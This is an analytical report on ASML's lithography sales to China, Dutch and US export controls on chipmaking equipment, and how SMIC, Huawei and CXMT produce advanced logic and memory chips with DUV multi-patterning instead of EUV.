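Chinese spending more than tripled between 2022 and 2024. Part of the increase came from old orders. In 2021 and 2022 ASML could not build enough DUV machines, and its Chinese customers received far fewer than they had ordered. In 2023 some customers elsewhere postponed deliveries because demand for electronics had weakened or their fabs were not ready. ASML's *Annual Report 2023* explains that the company delivered those machines to buyers it had been unable to supply. According to TechPowerUp, Peter Wennink, then chief executive, said this allowed ASML to fill Chinese orders for machines that make mature and "midcritical" chips, which use older and mid-range processes. TrendForce reports that finance chief Roger Dassen traced the strong Chinese sales of 2023 to orders ASML had received at the end of 2022.

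Old orders explain 2023 better than 2024, when Chinese spending rose by another €2.9 billion. Weak demand elsewhere probably still played a part, since Taiwan's spending with ASML almost halved that year. But Chinese chipmakers were also building new capacity. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, according to Hindustan Times. ASML warns investors that countries seeking self-sufficiency could build more chipmaking capacity than the world needs. A Chinese chipmaker may therefore order machines to support self-sufficiency even when the commercial case is weak.

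Chinese buyers also had reason to hurry, because the Dutch government extended its export controls to the most capable DUV machines in 2023 and the United States tightened its own rules that October. IO+ reports that two Chinese memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. In October 2025, Dassen dismissed concerns about stockpiling, according to Parameter. He pointed instead to a "very high cycle in China", Taipei Times (2025) reports.

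Dassen has an interest in presenting the demand as lasting, because customers who have stockpiled machines will need fewer later. But sales have not collapsed so far, as they would have if buyers had simply moved several years of orders forward. In July 2025 ASML expected China to provide about 25 per cent of that year's revenue, and the actual share was higher on either measure. Its early forecast of Chinese demand for 2026 now looks too low as well. Dassen told analysts in October 2026 that demand for mainstream logic and memory chips was strong, that new fabs were opening, and that he expected this to continue in 2027 and beyond.

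But continued buying does not rule out stockpiling. The MATCH Act gives Chinese chipmakers a new reason to buy early, as earlier rules did. Sales figures don't show which machines they bought for immediate use and which they bought to stockpile. Most likely, old orders started the surge, new fabs sustained it, and fear of tighter controls brought some purchases forward.

### Who buys the machines

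ASML's accounts do not break down Chinese sales by customer, but the main buyers are known:

- **SMIC**, a contract chipmaker, makes everything from mature chips to AI processors such as Huawei's Ascend 950.
- **Hua Hong** is also a contract chipmaker, and concentrates on mature chips.
- **CXMT** makes DRAM.
- **YMTC** makes flash memory, which stores data in phones, PCs and data centres.
- **Companies linked to Huawei** run or are building fabs of their own. IO+ lists Huawei itself as an ASML client, but Huawei is mainly a chip designer, so machines meant for its chips would more likely go to these companies or to SMIC.

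The same immersion machine can print a 28 nm chip for a car or, through multi-patterning, the finer layers of an AI accelerator, so it is hard to tell from a sale to SMIC how many AI chips will result. Sales to memory makers are just as hard to classify. Hindustan Times reports that the chip industry is counting on new Chinese supplies of older memory chips to bring down soaring prices, but a DRAM maker could use some of the same equipment to produce memory for accelerators.

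### How many machines China has

Immersion machines are the most important part of the trade for AI. They sold for an average of €79 million in 2025, according to ASML's annual accounts, compared with about €13 million for a 248 nm machine and €6 million for an i-line machine. The NXT:1980Di is one of the models that ASML has sold to China. The United States restricted its shipment in October 2023, but heise online's *Lithography systems* (2025) still listed it among the machines that ASML was allowed to sell there.

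ASML does not disclose how many immersion machines it sells to China each year, but its accounts allow an estimate. China bought about €8.1 billion of equipment in 2025, none of it EUV. ASML's worldwide sales of equipment other than EUV and immersion machines were only €2.6 billion, so China must have spent at least €5.5 billion on immersion machines, more than half of the €10.3 billion that ASML earned from them. At the average price, that is 70 machines. If China bought only immersion machines, the number would be 103. This maximum could be somewhat higher if the models sold to China cost less than average.

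Published counts of the machines already in China range from about 300 to about 1,400, because they cover different things:

| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Over 300 | ASML systems operating in China, in a report on the servicing of DUV machines |
| At least 340 | DUV machines in Chinese fabs, a description that could include some made by Nikon |
| 343 | Probably the same estimate as 340, before rounding |
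| About 1,400 | ASML systems of all kinds, including older and simpler ones |

The counts of 300 to 343 probably cover only immersion machines, although the reports do not specify this. Hindustan Times reports that its figure of 340 is more than double the number at the end of 2023, so Chinese fabs have added at least 170 since then. The method used above for 2025 suggests that China bought roughly 140 to 220 immersion machines in 2024 and 2025 together, which is consistent with that increase. A count of all DUV machines should be far higher, because ASML sold 490 dry (non-immersion) DUV machines worldwide between 2023 and 2025, compared with 385 immersion machines, and had already been selling dry ones for many years.

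A total of 1,400 built up over decades is also plausible. ASML sold more than 1,700 systems of all kinds worldwide in those three years, including 524 for measurement and inspection. But 1,400 is a poor guide to China's capacity to make AI chips, because many of the systems cannot print the finest layers and some do not print at all.

### Servicing and upgrades

ASML does not publish its service revenue from China, but subtracting its equipment sales there from its total sales there gives an estimate. For 2025 that leaves about €1.4 billion (€9.5 billion minus €8.1 billion), give or take €0.1 billion because the 33 per cent is rounded. Servicing and upgrades made up about 15 per cent of ASML's sales in China, compared with 25 per cent worldwide. In 2023 they brought in roughly €0.9 billion from China.

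China's lack of EUV machines explains part of the gap. ASML's *Financial performance* names upgrades to these machines as one of the main reasons service revenue grew in 2025. US rules also limit the support that American citizens and residents can give to China's advanced fabs. Some customers may do more of the maintenance themselves or hire other firms.

Service revenue should be steadier than machine sales because it depends on the number of machines in use, not new orders. It also understates how much Chinese fabs rely on ASML, since the failure of a relatively cheap part can stop a scanner from working.

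### How other toolmakers compare

The largest suppliers of a fab's other equipment are three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and Japan's Tokyo Electron. ASML got 19 per cent of its revenue from China in the first nine months of 2026, and Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron both get a larger share of theirs from the country, according to Hindustan Times.

ASML's share is lower partly because none of its EUV sales go to China. It depends much more on China for sales of its other equipment, about 63 per cent of which China bought in 2025. Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron have no product line that is both as large as EUV and completely closed to Chinese customers. The same is true of Lam Research, which specialises in etching and deposition, and KLA, which specialises in inspection, so they are probably more exposed to China than ASML's overall figure would suggest.

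ASML is becoming less dependent on China even in DUV. If sales of non-EUV equipment grow as ASML forecasts, they will reach roughly €16 billion in 2026, while China buys less than it did in 2025. China's share of those sales should therefore fall to around 45 per cent.

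## How the existing export controls work

Exporting an ASML machine to China may require permission from both the Dutch and US governments. The Netherlands controls exports from its own territory, and the United States claims control over some foreign-made machines because they contain American parts or depend on American technology. For a scanner shipped from Veldhoven, the Dutch licence usually determines whether the export can go ahead, because the United States exempts Dutch exports from its broadest claims. The threat behind the MATCH Act is that the United States could end this exemption by changing its own rules.

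### Dutch licences

Dutch export controls follow EU law on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The EU's common list of these goods draws mainly on the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use technology. Each EU country issues its own licences and enforces the rules itself, according to *New Momentum, Old Problems*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. ASML therefore applies to the Dutch government for export licences rather than to the EU.

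EU law lets a member country add national controls for reasons of public security, and the Netherlands did so for DUV machines in 2023. This contradicts the claim in the same analysis that the Netherlands and Japan cannot control goods that Wassenaar leaves out.

The Dutch government prefers to judge applications case by case instead of imposing blanket bans, IO+ reported in November 2026. It can approve a machine for a fab that makes car chips and refuse the same model to a fab that makes AI chips. However, this makes it hard for outsiders to tell what the policy is.

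### How US law reaches a Dutch machine

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, runs the American export control system. Its rules always cover goods made in the United States, even after they have gone abroad. To control a machine made in the Netherlands, the bureau needs a legal link between the machine and the United States.

The de minimis rule provides one through the machine's parts:

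**US share = value of controlled US parts / value of the machine**

For most goods going to China, the United States claims control if this share exceeds 25 per cent. An immersion scanner at ASML's average 2025 price of €79 million would need about €20 million of controlled American parts to exceed that threshold. But the bureau has lowered the threshold to zero for several kinds of chipmaking equipment, so a single American chip inside the machine can be enough.

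Under the foreign direct product rule, the value of the American parts does not matter. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) applies this rule to chipmaking tools in any of three situations:

- The toolmaker used controlled US technology or software to make the tool.
- The factory that made the tool depends on major equipment derived from US technology.
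- The tool contains a component, such as a chip, that came from a factory of that kind.

The last condition is very broad. American equipment is so common in chip factories that the bureau presumes it helped make every chip. Modern scanners need chips to work, so any modern scanner is likely to meet the condition.

In practice, the reach of the US claim depends on the exemptions. The bureau exempts exports from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea or Taiwan. It reasons that these governments belong to international control agreements and can restrict important equipment themselves. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024), a copy of the regulation, still listed the Netherlands and Japan in May 2026.

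Despite the exemption, ASML would need a US licence to ship one of its less advanced immersion machines from Taiwan to certain blacklisted Chinese buyers. It would also need a licence to transfer such a machine to one of those buyers from another user inside China.

The Entity List is the US blacklist of foreign companies. An exporter needs a licence to send a listed company goods that are subject to US export controls. Listing a company does not by itself extend those controls to foreign-made goods, so the Bureau of Industry and Security attaches a foreign direct product rule to some entries.

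American export controls also restrict what people can do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced a licence requirement for "US persons" (citizens, residents and companies) who support the production of certain advanced chips in China. It can apply even when the equipment is entirely foreign. A year later the bureau relaxed the limit for people who work for companies based in closely allied countries, including the Netherlands. The bureau said it did not want to make it harder for Americans to work for such companies, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. An American engineer at ASML therefore has more freedom than one at a Chinese toolmaker, but the change does not lift controls on American-made spare parts.

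### Machines, buyers and fabs

Governments can control a type of machine, a named buyer or a particular fab. Each method has its own weakness.

A ban on a type of machine applies to every buyer in the targeted country, so no Chinese fab can buy an EUV scanner, even to make chips for washing machines. Such a ban is relatively easy to enforce, because ASML knows which model it is selling. But it blocks harmless uses too, so governments hesitate to extend it to machines that many ordinary fabs need.

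The Entity List targets buyers by name. An exporter can check the list in minutes, but an unlisted company may belong to a listed one.

Under US rules, an exporter needs a licence for American goods if it knows they will go to a Chinese facility that makes "advanced-node" chips. These include logic chips made with processes of 16 nm or below and the denser kinds of memory. If an advanced fab is physically connected to a mature one, the US Bureau of Industry and Security treats the two buildings as a single facility unless the exporter can show that they operate separately.

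The bureau has to update its definition of an advanced chip as engineering changes. Until December 2024, it defined advanced DRAM by a half-pitch of 18 nm or less. Chipmakers could stay above 18 nm and still increase memory density by using more compact cells or stacking dies. The bureau therefore switched to the area of each memory cell and the number of bits per square millimetre, which also brought HBM into the definition.

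The choice between these methods matters most for ASML's older immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. In December 2024 the bureau moved machines of this class from a list that requires a licence for all of China to one aimed at named buyers, accepting that they have legitimate uses in mature fabs. The Netherlands controls the same machines by type, so a sale to any Chinese buyer needs a Dutch licence, but the Dutch government can still consider the buyer and the fab when deciding whether to grant one.

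### From EUV to immersion, 2019 to 2024

The controls first applied to EUV scanners, ASML's most advanced machines. ASML's licence to export one to China lapsed in 2019, and the Dutch government did not renew it. In January 2020, EFE's *El tira y afloja entre China y Trump arrastra a ASML* reported that ASML was urging the government to approve the export, which had been delayed since the previous summer by pressure from President Trump. Chinese chipmakers then turned to DUV machines, which they could still buy freely, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

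The United States responded in October 2022 with controls on advanced chips, on the equipment needed to make them and on support from US persons. The foreign direct product rules it added that month covered advanced chips and supercomputers but not scanners. American toolmakers lost business with China's advanced fabs, while ASML and its Japanese competitors could still sell immersion machines to those fabs. The controls would have limited value, and would mainly hurt American companies, unless the Netherlands and Japan joined in.

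After an agreement with Washington and Tokyo, the Dutch government began requiring export licences in September 2023 for the more capable immersion machines, the NXT:2000i and later models. Late that year it also partly revoked a licence to ship two models to China, according to Gore-Langton's *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (2026). Mint's *US-China tech war* quotes ASML executives as saying in January 2024 that they expected no licences for the NXT:2000i and later models in China that year. They estimated that the restrictions would cost the company 10 to 15 per cent of its Chinese equipment sales, but its total sales to China rose in 2024.

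The Dutch rules did not cover older immersion machines, even though chipmakers can use them for multi-patterning. In October 2023 the bureau brought its equipment list closer to the Dutch and Japanese lists, but it also set the de minimis threshold at zero for the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i when they were meant for fabs making advanced logic chips. ASML then needed American permission to export these machines from the Netherlands to such fabs, even though the Dutch government did not control them.

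Under the US rule, the zero threshold would not apply if the exporting country put the machines on its own control list. The Netherlands did that in September 2024, and ASML has since applied to the Dutch government for licences for both models. The government regained the licensing decision, but only by adopting a control that the United States had wanted. The licence requirement also widened to cover mature fabs.

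### Other suppliers and subsidiaries

By late 2024, the bureau had found that Chinese companies of concern were still buying equipment made outside the United States with American technology. In December it responded with two foreign direct product rules. One covers the most advanced tools sent to any buyer in China, and the other covers a wider range of equipment but only for selected companies on the Entity List. The bureau added 140 names to the list that month and applied the wider rule to 16 entries, nine of them new, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024).

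Because 33 countries were exempt, the new rules mainly affected suppliers elsewhere. The Netherlands still controlled ASML's exports from its territory, and the bureau relied on the Dutch government to refuse sales that the bureau itself would have refused.

The December rules also covered products that help a fab get more out of scanners it already has. These included hardware and software that raise the productivity of controlled DUV machines, software for designing multi-patterned chips, and instruments that improve the alignment between layers. Exporters now need a US licence to send American products of these kinds to the selected companies.

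A listed company's restrictions still did not apply to its legally separate subsidiaries unless they were on the Entity List themselves. In September 2025 the bureau issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 per cent owned by listed parties. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* explains that the bureau adds the stakes together, so a company owned 30 per cent by one listed party and 20 per cent by another would be covered. An affiliate would also inherit any foreign direct product rule that applied to one of its owners, even a minority owner, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months*.

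The rule was in force for about six weeks before the United States suspended it on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce. In return, China suspended restrictions on rare-earth exports. In November 2026 the bureau extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, and Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that the requirements will return after that date unless the bureau acts again. Whether exporters have to apply an ownership test to Chinese chipmakers therefore depends on talks about minerals and tariffs as well as on the security case.

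CSIS partly attributes the Dutch government's decision to take control of the chipmaker Nexperia to American pressure connected with the rule. China retaliated against Nexperia, and the resulting shortages stopped production at Honda factories in Mexico.

### What changed in 2026

The main new equipment control of 2026 targeted particular fabs. In April the Commerce Department sent letters ordering American toolmakers to halt some shipments to two facilities of the contract chipmaker Hua Hong, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *US Halts Chip Tool Shipments to China's Hua Hong* (2026). Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA were believed to be among the recipients. The letters followed news that Hua Hong's subsidiary Huali was preparing a 7 nm process in Shanghai.

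Such letters let the department act against a single site within days, without writing a general rule. But they bind only the companies that receive them. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, welcomed the step but warned that it would have no effect unless it also covered shipments from the American companies' overseas subsidiaries. Hua Hong could also buy replacements from Chinese or other foreign suppliers. The Netherlands and Japan still decide whether to allow scanner exports, since no American company makes scanners.

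Until the end of 2025, TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix had "validated end-user" status, which let them import controlled American equipment for their Chinese fabs without applying for individual licences. All three now depend on approvals that the US government renews annually, according to a Tom's Hardware article reposted by SoylentNews.

In November the bureau issued another large rule, on AI chips and the data centres that use them (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026), but it did not change who may buy a scanner.

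### One scanner and three buyers

Suppose that in December 2026 ASML wants to ship a new NXT:1980i from Veldhoven to China. The machine needs a Dutch licence whichever fab is buying it, but its chance of being shipped depends on the fab. In the table, "mature fab" means a Chinese-owned fab that makes no advanced chips, does not belong to a listed company and does not share a building with one.

| | Advanced SMIC fab | Mature-chip fab | Foreign-owned fab |
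|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of the scanner | Needs a Dutch licence, probably refused | Needs a Dutch licence, often granted | Needs a Dutch licence, with good prospects |
| Spare parts from the United States | Need a US licence, normally refused | Generally allowed, though some parts may need a licence | Allowed within the terms of the annual US licence |
| Spare parts from the Netherlands | Restricted, on terms that are not public | Allowed, with a Dutch licence where the part requires one | Allowed, with a Dutch licence where the part requires one |
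| Servicing by ASML | Restricted, on terms that are not public | Allowed | Allowed |

The Dutch government decides whether the scanner can go to the SMIC fab, because the machine comes from the Netherlands and the exemption from the American rules applies. It will probably refuse, but it is not required to, since the Dutch rules do not ban this model outright. If the machine came from the United States, the bureau would review the application with a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse unless there were a strong reason to approve. SMIC has been on the Entity List since 2020, and the end-use rule separately covers any fab that makes advanced chips.

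Servicing at advanced fabs is the least transparent part of the export controls. CSIS says that the Netherlands and Japan have taken significant and often discreet steps to stop toolmakers from supplying and servicing these fabs. Its account suggests that there are real limits, but does not show whether ASML may still repair a particular machine at SMIC or replace a given part. Parts from ASML's American factories need US approval whatever the Dutch government decides.

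The mature fab has much better prospects. By the estimate in the previous section, ASML sold at least 70 immersion machines to China in 2025, when the Dutch licence requirement already covered both the NXT:1970i and the NXT:1980i. Unless most of those machines were models older than these two, the Dutch government must have approved many sales. Servicing is generally lawful too.

Foreign-owned fabs in China are treated differently from Chinese-owned ones. Some make chips near or beyond the US threshold for advanced production, and a Chinese owner of such a fab would probably be refused a licence. TSMC says its annual licence lets suppliers ship US-controlled goods to its Nanjing fab without seeking their own licences. Samsung and SK hynix have one-year waivers to import foreign DUV machines, according to CSIS. Because these permissions last only a year, the companies have to plan multi-year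 investments around them.

With a newer scanner, the differences between the three would largely disappear. ASML has said it did not expect licences for the NXT:2000i or later models in China, and even TSMC's and Samsung's fabs in China cannot get an EUV machine.

### Where enforcement is difficult

A fab can switch to more advanced chips using machines it already has. Huali's website describes Hua Hong's Fab 6 as a 28/22 nm site, but Reuters' sources say that research on 7 nm chips began there in 2025. The website does not mention 8a, the other fab named in the April letters. The same immersion scanner can serve both 28/22 nm and 7 nm processes, so a scanner may later help to make AI accelerators even if its export licence was justified when it was sold.

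The bureau tries to detect such changes by requiring sellers to act on warning signs, which it calls red flags. One is an order from a mature fab for equipment designed for advanced chips. Another is a request to service a machine that has been altered for more advanced work, or whose export licence is in doubt. The seller must resolve the red flag before it continues. Toolmakers must therefore investigate their own customers, although they may lose business if they find something.

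The bureau showed that stricter monitoring is possible when it created an exception for one listed company in 2024. The exception allows purchases of older equipment, but suppliers must give 45 days' notice of a shipment and report each installation within 30 days. They must also confirm, every year for at least five years after they last service the equipment, that it is not making advanced chips. The exception excludes the immersion machines that matter most here. Hundreds of them are already in China, so supervising every fab this closely would take far more staff.

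It is easier to write rules about moving machines between fabs than to detect such moves. Under US rules, a controlled machine in China needs a new licence if its user or purpose changes. It doesn't need one if it is stored in a warehouse before going to the fab the exporter originally intended. Scanners need regular servicing, so ASML's engineers may notice if one is missing, but they are less likely to notice if the owner does its own maintenance.

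Purchases through affiliates are harder to stop while the Affiliates Rule is suspended. Exporters are still supposed to be suspicious of a new customer that shares senior managers or leading engineers with a listed company, or that asks for an item originally designed for a listed company. They should also question an order for chipmaking equipment from a distributor with no factory, because toolmakers normally install the equipment for its final user.

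The ownership test, if it returns, would not cover a fab that a listed chipmaker controls through board seats while holding 49 per cent of the shares. It would also have little effect on scanners shipped from the Netherlands, because they are exempt from the relevant foreign direct product rule. It would matter more for American toolmakers and for the American parts in ASML's supply chain.

China can also build its own chipmaking tools with imported components. The bureau requires a licence for listed American components if a company headquartered in China will use them to develop or produce certain chipmaking equipment. In December 2024 it clarified that the requirement also applies when another manufacturer first builds the component into a larger foreign-made part. The requirement applies only to goods under US jurisdiction, so a European or Japanese component without a sufficient American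 link is subject to the exporting country's controls, if there are any. Component controls matter for work such as Huali's on 7 nm chips, which has had support from SiCarrier, a Chinese toolmaker backed by Huawei.

Much of the equipment that worries US officials reached China through direct sales by the manufacturers. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *New Investigation Reveals U.S. and Allied Companies Boosted the CCP's Semiconductor Industry* (2025) lists ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research among the companies that made large returns from such sales. Better enforcement would do little to stop sales that the rules allow, so closing the remaining routes would require stricter rules as well as people to administer them. CSIS reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security has lost many experienced staff and cut back its contacts with foreign governments, which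 it needs to track machines across borders.

### The suspected EUV machine

In June 2026, US suspicions extended to EUV machines, the one type that China has never been allowed to buy. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick told senior ASML executives that Washington believed one could be operating in China, Gore-Langton writes, citing a Bloomberg report. ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine there, "nor have we shipped to China any component, module or equipment specially designed" for one. It also circulated a document in Washington titled "No indication of any ASML EUV system in China", according to The Next Web.

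US officials also alleged that ASML had exported EUV-related components and transport equipment to China. Speaking anonymously, they told Bloomberg they had indications that ASML was not acting in good faith, but declined to provide evidence because the information was sensitive. The Commerce Department did not answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had proof.

A complete machine would be very hard to hide. It weighs about 180 tonnes, is roughly the size of a school bus and needs constant servicing. ASML has sold only a few hundred, to a handful of customers, so it should notice if one disappeared. A stolen or diverted machine would also take months to reassemble and would then need parts that only ASML and its partners make. ASML has an interest in denying that a machine was diverted, but these obstacles would exist regardless of what it said.

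The allegation about components is harder to rule out. ASML's denial covers only its own shipments of parts "specially designed" for EUV, not parts that work in several kinds of machine or parts that others resold. Such parts could help Chinese engineers study EUV or build their own equipment, but having them is very different from operating an ASML scanner.

No public evidence for either allegation appears to have emerged since June. In November, IO+ was still reporting that ASML had not shipped any EUV machines to China. Washington had raised similar suspicions before without producing proof, but it may hold intelligence it cannot release. Based on the public evidence, it is unlikely that an ASML EUV machine is working in a Chinese fab. A serial number, photograph or shipping record could change that assessment.

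## How China makes AI chips without EUV machines

SMIC prints AI chips with immersion DUV machines, using multi-patterning for the finest layers. Its newest process packs transistors about as densely as a TSMC process that uses EUV, but takes more machine time and wastes more chips. Huawei's Ascend accelerators are the most important AI chips made this way. In 2026 Huawei will probably produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia, and a shortage of memory seems to limit its output more than a shortage of logic dies.

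### How multi-patterning works

An immersion machine can print lines at a pitch of about 76 nm in one exposure, twice the 38 nm half-pitch given earlier. The finest wiring in SMIC's newest process has a pitch of 32.5 nm. A low NA EUV machine, which can reach about 26 nm, could print those lines in one exposure.

The simplest way to get finer lines from an immersion machine is to divide the pattern between two masks. The fab prints every second line, etches those lines into a hard layer under the resist, applies fresh resist and prints the remaining lines in the gaps. Each new line has to land exactly halfway between its neighbors. If the lines and gaps should all be 20 nm wide, a 3 nm shift in the second set makes one gap 23 nm wide and the next 17 nm.

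Self-aligned double patterning avoids this error by growing the second set of lines from the first:

1. The scanner prints temporary lines, called mandrels, at twice the final pitch.
2. The fab coats the mandrels with a thin film of even thickness.
3. It etches straight down, which removes the film from the tops of the mandrels and the floor between them but leaves a thin wall, or spacer, on each side.
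4. It removes the mandrels. Each one leaves two spacers behind, so there are now twice as many lines at half the pitch.
5. It etches the spacer pattern into the layer below.
6. It uses one or more further exposures to cut the long parallel lines into the separate pieces that the circuit needs.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning repeats steps 2 to 4 with the spacers as new mandrels, which halves the pitch again. *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports signs of this sequence in a Huawei phone chip that SemiAnalysis took apart. The chip's fins, the thin ridges of silicon that form its transistors, are about 32 nm apart, a quarter of a likely starting pitch of 128 nm.

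| Method | Finest pitch from a 76 nm starting pattern | Exposures | Rounds of spacers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single exposure | 76 nm | 1 | 0 |
| Two masks | 38 nm | 2 | 0 |
| Self-aligned double patterning | 38 nm | 1, plus cuts | 1 |
| Self-aligned quadruple patterning | 19 nm | 1, plus cuts | 2 |

Without EUV, a layer that would need one EUV exposure and one etch can instead need an immersion exposure for the mandrels, two rounds of deposition and etching for the spacers, and another exposure and etch for each cut mask.

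Self-aligned methods also produce errors. If the mandrels are 1 nm too wide, every second gap comes out 1 nm too wide and the others 1 nm too narrow. In quadruple patterning, flaws in the first set of spacers also carry over to the second set. Each cut is a separate exposure that must cut through one line without touching its neighbours, which are about 10 nm away in SMIC's finest wiring.

Three independent placement errors of 3 nm typically combine to about 5 nm, the square root of the sum of their squares, because they partly cancel out. If the errors always point the same way, they add up to 9 nm. Placement errors get worse as a fab relies more heavily on multi-patterning, according to Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography*. SMIC limits their effect by developing its circuit layouts and manufacturing process together. The extra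 exposures also wear out the scanners faster, so the scanners need regular inspection and new parts to stay accurate, according to VietTimes.

### What low yield costs

Industry insiders put the yield of advanced chips made with older lithography machines at about 40 per cent, compared with the usual 80 per cent, Hindustan Times reports. A simple model relates yield to the size of the chip and the number of defects:

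**yield = e^(−area × defect density)**

Defect density is the average number of fatal defects per unit of area, and e is about 2.718. If defects fall at random, the formula gives the chance that a die has none. For two dies of equal area, the ratio of defect densities is:

ln(0.4) / ln(0.8) = 4.1

The Chinese process would have about four times as many fatal defects per square centimetre. With a yield of 40 per cent instead of 80 per cent, it would need twice as many wafers to produce the same number of working chips.

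At the same defect density, larger dies have lower yields. The table assumes that the two reported yields are for a die of 400 square millimetres, about the size of each of the two logic dies in Huawei's Ascend 950, and applies the defect densities they imply to other die sizes.

| Die | Area (mm²) | Yield at 0.23 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.056 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 phone chip | 137 | 73% | 93% |
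| Ascend 950 logic die | 400 | 40% | 80% |
| Ascend 910C logic die | 665 | 22% | 69% |
| Near the limit of one exposure | 800 | 16% | 64% |

According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, this probably explains why Huawei made the 950's dies smaller than those of its predecessor, the 910C. At the higher defect density, the smaller size nearly doubles the share of each wafer's silicon that ends up in working dies.

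The model is only a rough guide. The insiders' figures do not include a die size, and if they are for small phone chips, yields for accelerators would be much worse. But a designer can switch off a faulty core and sell the rest of the chip, which raises the usable yield. Alignment errors can also spoil many neighbouring dies at once instead of falling at random.

Extra exposures add to the cost. In the example given earlier, a 3 nm wafer went through 70 lithography steps, 20 of them with EUV. Suppose that three immersion exposures could replace each EUV exposure. The lithography needed per working chip would then rise to:

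(50 + 20 × 3) / 70 × 80 / 40 = 3.1 times as much

SMIC's penalty is probably smaller, because its processes resemble older TSMC processes that use EUV for fewer layers. Yield alone causes a doubling, so the penalty is probably at least that large.

Scanner prices account for little of this penalty. Three immersion machines at the average 2025 price cost about €237 million, roughly the same as one low NA EUV machine. Most of the extra cost comes from additional masks, deposition and etching, discarded chips, and longer production times. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes around eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend processor, while TSMC takes about three months for similar processes, according to Tom's Hardware.

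### What SMIC has made

SMIC was shipping 7 nm-class chips by 2022, using a process it calls N+1. The second generation of that process, N+2, became widely known in late 2023 through the Kirin 9000s, the processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. Huawei, which had lost access to TSMC in 2020, used N+2 for two more phone processors before moving to N+3 with the Kirin 9030.

Ahmad and Wagner measured SMIC's N+3 in electron microscope images and compared it with TSMC's N6, a 7 nm-class process that uses EUV. N+3 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 108 million for N6. The finest wiring on the TSMC chip has a pitch of about 40 nm, which double patterning can produce, whereas SMIC's 32.5 nm pitch seems to need quadruple patterning. SMIC therefore matches N6 in density, but at a higher cost and with less control over the process.

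In *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, TechInsights independently identified the N+3 process and found it significantly less miniaturised than commercial 5 nm processes. Rajesh Krishnamurthy, a TechInsights analyst quoted by 3DTested, expects significant yield problems because the metal lines are so close together. TechInsights saw little improvement in the transistors' dimensions, but Ahmad and Wagner measured the spacing between transistor gates as 9.5 per cent tighter than in N+2.

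Density is also a poor guide to performance. Apple's low-power core does 20 per cent more integer work than the Kirin 9030 Pro's fastest core, while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5. The difference reflects Huawei's core design as well as SMIC's process.

These teardowns examined phone chips, and the evidence about accelerators is weaker. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading accelerator in 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from South Korea, so the chip is weak evidence of what SMIC can make. Epoch AI reports that Huawei had obtained about $500 million of TSMC wafers by getting around US controls. Huawei depends much more on SMIC for the Ascend 950, and Epoch AI believes SMIC makes that chip's logic dies on N+3.

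The 950 performs about 1 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, half as many as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. It comes in two versions with the same logic dies. The 950PR has slower memory and is meant for processing a user's prompt, which requires a lot of arithmetic but relatively little data from memory. The 950DT moves data two and a half times as fast, which makes it better suited to generating the answer and to training.

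### Memory without EUV

CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, also relies on multi-patterning. In September 2026 it announced mass production on its fifth-generation platform, G5, which yields at least 50 per cent more dies per wafer than G4, according to Global Times' *Chinese semiconductor firms report strong performances*. CXMT says it uses quadruple patterning to make the strips of silicon that hold the transistors, with a half-pitch of 11.95 nm. That is finer than the 13 nm a low NA EUV machine prints in a single exposure. TechInsights measured a half-pitch of 14.8 nm on G4 but has not yet analysed G5, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*.

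DRAM suits this method better than logic does, because a memory array repeats the same small pattern billions of times. CXMT has become a large producer, with three fabs that can each process about 100,000 wafers a month, and it plans to build enough new fabs to double its total capacity.

HBM is harder to make than ordinary DRAM because CXMT has to thin its DRAM dies, drill vertical connections through them and stack them without damaging any. The United States has restricted HBM exports to China since December 2024, and Chinese buyers pay several times the usual price for the memory through unofficial channels.

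CXMT has sent samples of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, to several Chinese chip designers. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* names Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, among those testing it. CXMT planned to begin limited production by the end of 2026 even though only 20 to 30 per cent of its HBM3E chips work, compared with about 70 per cent at SK hynix, according to a Reuters report in The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. In tests, CXMT's chips performed more like SK hynix's older HBM3.

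Small losses at each layer can produce yields this low, because one failed layer ruins the whole stack. In a stack of eight dies, a 96 per cent success rate per layer gives a total yield of about 70 per cent, while a rate of 84 per cent gives only 25 per cent. CXMT could therefore almost triple its output of working stacks from the same wafers if it stacked dies as well as SK hynix.

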